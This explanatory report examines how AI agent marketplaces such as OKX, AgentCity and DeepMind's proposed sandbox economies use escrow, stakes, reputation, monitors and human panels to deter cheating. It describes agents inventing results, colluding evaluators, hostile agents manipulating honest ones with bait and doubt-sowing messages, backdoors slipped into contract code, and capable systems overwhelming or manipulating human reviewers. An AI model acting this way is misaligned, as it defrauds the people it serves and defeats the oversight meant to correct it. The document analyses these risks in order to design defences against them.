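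### Escrow and evaluators at OKX

OKX, a cryptocurrency exchange, opened a marketplace for AI agents as a beta on 30 June 2026. The company compared it to Upwork, a website for hiring freelancers, according to The Block's *OKX AI unveils marketplace for agents to find work and get paid* (2026). Agents can offer services or post jobs. Payment for complex work goes through escrow, while standard services immediately charge a small amount for each request.

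The escrow rules in OKX's (2026) instructions for agents define three roles: a user agent, which posts the job and reviews the result; a provider, which does the work; and evaluators, which vote if the two disagree. Each agent has an ERC-8004 identity. The agents negotiate by encrypted message and handle the whole process without asking their principals to approve every step.

The evaluators vote in two stages. Each first submits a sealed vote that it cannot change and the others cannot read, and later reveals it. This stops evaluators from waiting to see how others voted and copying them, but they can still agree on their votes in private.

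Evaluators would have a reason to take care if they lost a stake for judging badly, but the platform needs some way to recognise bad judgement. If it slashes whoever votes against the majority, a cheat can get the verdict it wants by bribing two evaluators out of three, and the honest evaluator loses its stake. Jurca and Faltings found this weakness in paying reporters who agree. A platform could let the loser appeal to a larger panel and slash the first panel if the larger one overturned its decision, but each appeal would take time and money.

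Larger panels help when the evaluators make mistakes independently. If each is right 80% of the time, a majority of three is right about 90% of the time, and a majority of five about 94%. The improvement is smaller if the evaluators all run on the same language model, because they tend to misread the same evidence.

There is little evidence yet of how well OKX's system works. Around the time of the launch, *OKX Bets on AI Agents Being Crypto's Next Customers* reported that escrow and dispute resolution were still "coming soon". The early business was in cheap, repeated requests, such as market data and security checks before a transaction, which seldom justify a formal dispute. The Paypers' *OKX launches marketplace for AI agents to transact* says a partner, GenLayer, was contributing technology for resolving disputes.

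The closest thing to an outside assessment is Vouch, a rating service built at a hackathon. According to HackQuest, it has graded more than 277 live agents on the marketplace by their completed jobs, buyers' feedback, security scans and availability. These grades may help buyers choose an agent, but they don't show whether evaluators decided disputes correctly. Vouch is also not fully independent, because it sells its ratings on the OKX marketplace.

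### Who judges a dispute

Escrow gives power to whoever releases the payment. Ethereum's draft escrow standard, *ERC-8183*, lets the client fill that role. A client that has received a $20 report could reject it, keep the report and get its $20 back. It could also do nothing and still get its money back, because anyone can trigger a refund once the deadline has passed. A provider that accepts these terms has to rely on the client's reputation or deliver the work in small parts.

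An outside judge avoids this conflict of interest. At Abba Baba, a small marketplace for agents, company staff review every dispute during the beta. Its *Dispute Resolution* tells buyers to complain when the result never arrived, contained harmful code or data, or had nothing to do with the request. People can judge such cases fairly quickly. A list of 500 addresses, 30 of them plausible but invented, does not clearly fit any of these descriptions, although a buyer might well call it fraud.

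Staff can't review every dispute if agents make millions of small deals, so some services are turning to AI judges. In late 2025, the American Arbitration Association and its international branch launched an "AI Arbitrator" that assesses claims and drafts decisions. Law360's *2026 Int'l Arbitration Trends* reports that the tool handled only construction disputes that the parties could argue entirely on paper, with no more than $25,000 at stake. The parties in such cases give the judge a fixed set of documents, but a dispute between agents may depend on undocumented actions that one agent took on its own computer.

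A project called Mimir, which runs on a test network connected to OKX, also has an AI decide, but it makes the parties agree on the evidence in advance. Two parties deposit money behind opposite answers to a factual question and name a source and a deadline. For instance, the question might be what the website of FIFA, football's governing body, will show about a World Cup finalist. At the deadline, an AI reads the source and the contract pays the winner. This method would suit the claim about the company register, but it gives no protection if the source is wrong or the AI misreads it. Mimir advertises that it has no committees or manual disputes, which might otherwise correct the result.

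Many claims are worth too little to justify paying a careful judge. If a review costs $2, a buyer won't ask for one over a $1 job unless the warrant is large enough to repay the cost. The platform could instead check a random sample of claims at its own expense. But if it checked one claim in 20 and detected 80% of the lies in that sample, each lie would have only a 4% chance of being caught. The warrant would then have to exceed 500 to deter the seller who gains 20 from a false claim, and an honest seller would have to deposit the same amount.

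## Designs that combine policing, reputation and stakes

When a platform catches an agent cheating, it can suspend the agent, confiscate its stake and lower its reputation at the same time. In the deterrence condition, the chance of detection, p, multiplies both the stake and the lost future business, so better monitoring makes both stronger deterrents.

### One lie in AgentCity

*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) sets out a full design of this kind for agents that have different owners but work on shared projects. Agents vote on how to divide a project into tasks and on each task's budget, deadline and quality standard. Software enforces those terms through contracts on a blockchain. People judge suspected breaches and decide the penalties. Every agent has a registered human principal, who is responsible for it and for any agents it creates.

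Suppose an agent with a reputation of 0.8, on a scale from 0 to 1, wins a job checking 500 suppliers' addresses and invents 30 of the results. It deposited 1,000 units when it registered and has put up a further stake for this job.

1. Before anyone checks the work, the agent files a cryptographic fingerprint of its activity log, so it can't rewrite the log afterwards.
2. A program called the Guardian compares the agent's behaviour with its usual behaviour. If the two differ enough, the Guardian freezes the job and alerts a panel of human adjudicators.
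3. If the panel finds that the agent cheated, it can order the platform to slash the stake. Half the money goes to the platform's treasury and half to an insurance pool.
4. The platform lowers the agent's reputation, which reduces its pay and its chance of winning later jobs.
5. If the agent's reputation falls below 0.1, it loses access to the marketplace. The panel can also ban it outright.

The Guardian could easily miss this lie because it compares an agent with its own past, so one that had always invented some of its results would look normal. For valuable jobs, AgentCity can also have several agents do the same work and compare the results, but somebody has to pay for the work several times.

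After each job, the agent's new reputation is

λ × old reputation + (1 − λ) × score for the job,

where λ controls how slowly the record changes. If λ is 0.9, a value chosen here for illustration, and the invented addresses earn a score of zero, the agent's reputation falls from 0.8 to 0.72. With the default settings, its reward for a job is

b(1 − f) × [1 + 0.5(ρ − 0.5)],

where b is the agent's bid, f is the share that goes in fees and ρ is its reputation. The part in square brackets ranges from 0.75 to 1.25, and the treasury pays for any bonus above 1. On a job worth 100 after fees, the agent's reward drops from 115 to 111.

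The lie also makes later jobs harder to win. AgentCity ranks bids by a score weighted 60% on reputation and skill and 40% on price. An agent with exactly the right skills would have to lower its price by 12% of the job's budget to make up for the lost 0.08 of reputation.

These consequences are mild for one lie. With the same λ, the agent would need 20 scores of zero in a row to fall below 0.1, although the contract code also allows a larger deduction at once. Most of the immediate deterrence therefore has to come from the stake and the threat of a ban. Ruan and Zhang's deterrence condition leaves out reputation and counts only the part of the stake that the agent would lose. This is a sensible precaution, since some agents will plan to leave after one theft.

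### A score that owners cannot sell

Owners can sell a reputation on ERC-8004, but AgentCity's published contract code has no function for moving a score from one agent to another. Only approved regulatory agents and the contracts that record verified results can change a score. The score depends on checks of the agent's work rather than on customers' ratings, so reviewers can't collude by posting false ratings. Every newcomer starts at 0.5, and a larger deposit doesn't buy a higher score.

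An owner could still sell the secret key that controls the agent. The buyer could then use the agent's reputation, while the platform would hold the seller responsible until someone changed the registered principal. That liability should discourage such sales, but it doesn't make them impossible.

Getting rid of a bad score looks easier. Under the published code, an agent with no job in progress can leave, take back its 1,000 units and register again with a score of 0.5. A ban applies only to one agent's address, so the principal could register another agent. The panel can freeze all of a principal's agents, and the platform's registrar might recognise a returning principal, but the registration code doesn't check the principal's record.

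### What Ruan and Zhang have tested

In the April 2026 version of the paper, the main experiments were still in progress. Ruan and Zhang had run only small pilots, with five agents and mock contracts. The pilots confirmed that the test market produced the expected conflict between private gain and the common good, but did not show that AgentCity resolved it.

In the planned experiment, 200 agents will work for 200 rounds, with 15% of them hostile from the start. It will compare a market without rules, one with rules only in the agents' instructions, one with enforceable contracts, and the full design. Halfway through, the researchers will add 15 hostile agents, remove 20 of the most reputable ones and declare one finished project a failure. Another experiment will compare the full design with no rules at sizes from 50 to 1,000 agents.

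Even good results would leave important questions open. The full version adds economic incentives and adjudication in one step, so the experiment can't separate their effects. A program with fixed rules will play the adjudicators, which will make them more consistent than real people. The finances also need work, because with the default settings the treasury would take in about $51,000 a month and pay out $98,700.

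### A barter market under attack

Ng and Shen (2026) report results from a simpler market in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*. Eighteen agents, all running DeepSeek-V3, each produced one of three goods. An agent lost 1 point for each unit it made and earned 3 points for each unit it consumed of the other two goods, so it had to trade. Each agent could trade only with its seven to nine neighbours. When it received an offer, it could accept, refuse, or take the goods and give nothing in return.

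The agents could send messages and saw how each partner had treated them before. Their instructions said that they had no obligation to cooperate and should maximise their own points. Ng and Shen ran the market for 200 rounds and added four hostile agents after round 50, four after round 100 and eight after round 150. By the end, 16 of the 34 agents were hostile and cheated in every trade they settled.

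The researchers compared seven additions to this market with a version that had only messages. The table shows the average honest agent's points.

| Addition | How it works | Rounds 1–50 | Rounds 151–200 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation | A neutral program completes the exchange if both sides ask it to | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
| Network rewiring | Agents see reputation scores and can drop or request neighbours | 339 | 336 | 1,352 |
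| Governance | An automatic regulator warns, fines and then suspends suspicious agents | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
| None | Messages only | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
| Contracts | Two agents can sign a deal with a penalty of 6 for breaking it | 271 | 287 | 1,130 |
| Reputation | Everyone sees a score based on past trades | 283 | 256 | 1,105 |
| Complaints | A victim pays 1 to complain; a guilty agent loses 5 and the victim receives 3 | 206 | 189 | 852 |
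| Paid sanctions | An agent can spend 1 to take 3 from another | 189 | 160 | 685 |

Trade continued in every version, so messages and the agents' own memories were enough to keep this market going. Only mediation, rewiring and governance improved on them. Ng and Shen ran each version once, so the smaller differences are unreliable.

Mediation did best because neither side could cheat once both had asked for it. Agents used it for 58% of their trades, and it cost them nothing. They made fewer trades than in the version with only messages (8,330 versus 12,563) but earned more in total. Contracts offered similar protection but took much more work, and the agents completed only 2,717 trades. They also broke 21% of the contracts that came due, despite the penalty.

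Adding reputation alone did worse than adding nothing, possibly because every agent, including the hostile newcomers, began with a perfect score of 1, and a single cheat lowered it only to 0.9. In the rewiring version, agents saw the same scores but could also cut off bad partners, and honest agents earned 22% more than with reputation alone. This is some evidence for combining reputation scores with a way to act on them, but it comes from only one run of each version.

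Ng and Shen then gave the hostile agents their own language models and tried six sets of instructions for undermining the mediated market. The most damaging attack combined bait offers with private messages that cast doubt on honest agents' motives. It reduced the average honest agent's total by 13.3%, from 1,556 to 1,350. In rounds 51 to 100, trades between honest agents fell from 1,912 to 1,367. Honest agents still made a profit in every round, partly because those who found each other could use the mediator safely.

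The least successful attack raised the honest agents' total by 14%. Ng and Shen think the attackers accidentally made trading easier, but so large a gain from an attack also suggests that chance could explain much of the 13.3% loss. They call mediation robust because the honest agents' total stayed positive. That total also stayed positive against the simpler attackers in the market with only messages, and the researchers did not try their strongest attack there.

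The mediator had an easier task than most real mediators, because a program could check exactly which goods each side delivered. It would not have detected invented addresses in an otherwise complete file. Ng and Shen also tested mediation with reputation scores under attack, but published the result only as a graph, without a total. They left other combinations, such as mediation with governance, for later work.

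### Google DeepMind's bounded economies

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind propose similar combinations for much larger markets. They expect AI agents to start trading throughout the human economy unless someone sets limits. Agents can make thousands of decisions before a person can react. The paper cites as a warning the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading is thought to have triggered a sudden fall in share prices.

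The researchers therefore recommend designing bounded markets, which they call sandbox economies, with controlled connections to the outside. For instance, agents might have their own currency, with limits on exchanging it for ordinary money, so that a crash among agents would spread less easily beyond their market. A sealed market would be useless because its agents could do nothing for people outside it.

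In these markets, an agent's reputation could be a collection of signed credentials, such as a marketplace's confirmation that a seller completed a transaction. Regulators could revoke credentials, expel agents and perhaps outlaw deals with unregistered ones. Tomašev and colleagues consider automated oversight agents essential at this scale, but think these agents "cannot be effective on their own" and need the support of laws and human institutions.

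Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) give a further reason for such markets in *Distributional AGI Safety*. They argue that artificial general intelligence, an AI able to do any task that people routinely do, might first emerge from many specialised agents working together, in which case tests of single agents would miss it. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), an earlier paper on separating powers among agents, takes up this concern and warns that agents can behave badly as a group even if each one follows the rules. This is a problem for Ruan and Zhang, whose central claim is that making each agent answer to its owner will align the whole group.

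The December proposal has four layers of defence: the design of the market, minimum safety standards for each agent, monitoring, and regulation. Agents would have permanent identities linked to their legal owners, and a log that nobody could alter would record the agents' actions. Circuit breakers would slow or stop trading if activity rose suspiciously fast. Before a high-risk task, an agent would deposit a bond. If an independent AI overseer found that the agent had acted maliciously or negligently, the bond would go to the victim or an insurance pool.

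Both papers are proposals rather than reports of working systems. Tomašev and colleagues call for prototypes, starting with narrow and controllable uses. They doubt that human approval at the market's boundary would be enough, because a capable system could manipulate the reviewers or send them more requests than they could read. They also worry that careful agents would be slower and more expensive, and would lose business to careless ones. Safety certificates might let careful agents charge more, but only if buyers valued the certificates and the issuers checked agents properly.

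### When one mistake triggers every penalty

Tomašev and colleagues expect their layers to give enough protection if their failures are "largely uncorrelated", which is a demanding condition. They suggest that a single breach of trust could lead the platform to revoke an agent's identity, freeze its stake and mark its whole history for investigation. If the platform found a breach where there was none, an honest agent would suffer all three.

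Adding penalties doesn't make an enforcer's judgements more accurate. In the condition (p − q)(S + V) > G, where q is an honest agent's chance of punishment, it increases S + V but leaves the gap between p and q unchanged. An independent second check can reduce q. In the earlier example, a platform had 1,000 agents, 40 of them dishonest, and its enforcer caught 80% of the dishonest agents and wrongly accused 5% of the honest ones. The table shows how many agents the platform would punish if a second, equally accurate check had to agree with each accusation.

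| Second check | Dishonest agents punished | Honest agents punished |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | 48 |
| Independent of the first | 26 | 2 |
| Copies the first half the time | 29 | 25 |
| Always copies the first | 32 | 48 |

The independent check lets some cheats escape, so the total penalty needed to deter a gain of 100 rises from about 133 to 157. But an honest agent's expected loss falls from nearly 7 to about 0.4. A second check that always copies the first adds expense without adding protection.

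Ruan and Zhang try to make AgentCity's checks independent. The Guardian measures unusual behaviour with software from two companies, OpenAI and Voyage AI, and requires the two results to agree. If their scores follow a bell curve, each program would flag about 2.3% of honest jobs. Both would flag the same honest job only about once in 1,900 if their errors were independent, but the rate would stay at 2.3% if their errors were identical. Ruan and Zhang concede that common training data could give both programs the same weakness. Requiring agreement also helps a cheat, who may need to fool only one of them.

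Agents that check a job by repeating it can also share a weakness if they all run on the same language model. Ruan and Zhang recommend using models from several providers, which should help, although different models can still rely on the same outdated directory.

Their main protection against a false alarm is the human panel, which can release a frozen job and record the mistake. The panel has at least five members, who may not judge cases involving their own agents and can lose a stake for misconduct. Ruan and Zhang estimate that bribing enough members would cost 67% to 80% of a project's value. They conclude that bribery would be irrational, but someone who could steal the project's full value would still profit.

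Even if a panel separates the power to accuse from the power to punish, as Reay wanted for his posse, it may still rely on the accuser's evidence. AgentCity's adjudicators work from the activity record that the execution software produces. The fingerprint shows that nobody has changed the record since the agent filed it, but not that the record was true when filed. The published code also lets the Guardian slash a stake without the panel's approval, and the money then goes straight to the treasury and the insurance pool. It would be safer to let the Guardian freeze a job, which people can reverse, and leave slashing to the panel.

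A successful appeal should restore the agent's reputation as well as its money. If AgentCity cleared the agent but left its score at 0.72, the agent would need four perfect jobs to get back above 0.8 (again with a λ of 0.9), and the lower score would make those jobs harder to win.

AgentCity's penalties also share software, because it freezes jobs, slashes stakes and records reputations through contracts. One of its own agents turns the approved rules for each project into contract code. Ruan and Zhang estimate that if an attacker controlled both that agent and the program that compiles its code, a hidden backdoor would have a 50% to 70% chance of surviving every check. They suggest having several independent agents write the code and comparing the versions, but they have not built this. They also accept that the design has no defence if the panel is corrupt and most of the agents are hostile.

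Tomašev and colleagues want independent bodies to supply the AI judges and test them strictly. They would also hide the details from agents so that the monitoring is harder to game. Ruan and Zhang prefer public rules that anyone can inspect. Secrecy would hinder cheats like the merchants in Yang and colleagues' study, who tried to lie as much as they could without being penalized. But an honest agent can't easily appeal against a finding if it doesn't know what the monitor measured.

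For some claims, a platform can get evidence that doesn't depend on the original alarm. Adjudicators could compare the 500 addresses with a dated copy of the official company register. This would reveal the 30 wrong results even if the Guardian had noticed nothing, and it would clear an honest agent that was flagged only because it worked in an unusual way.
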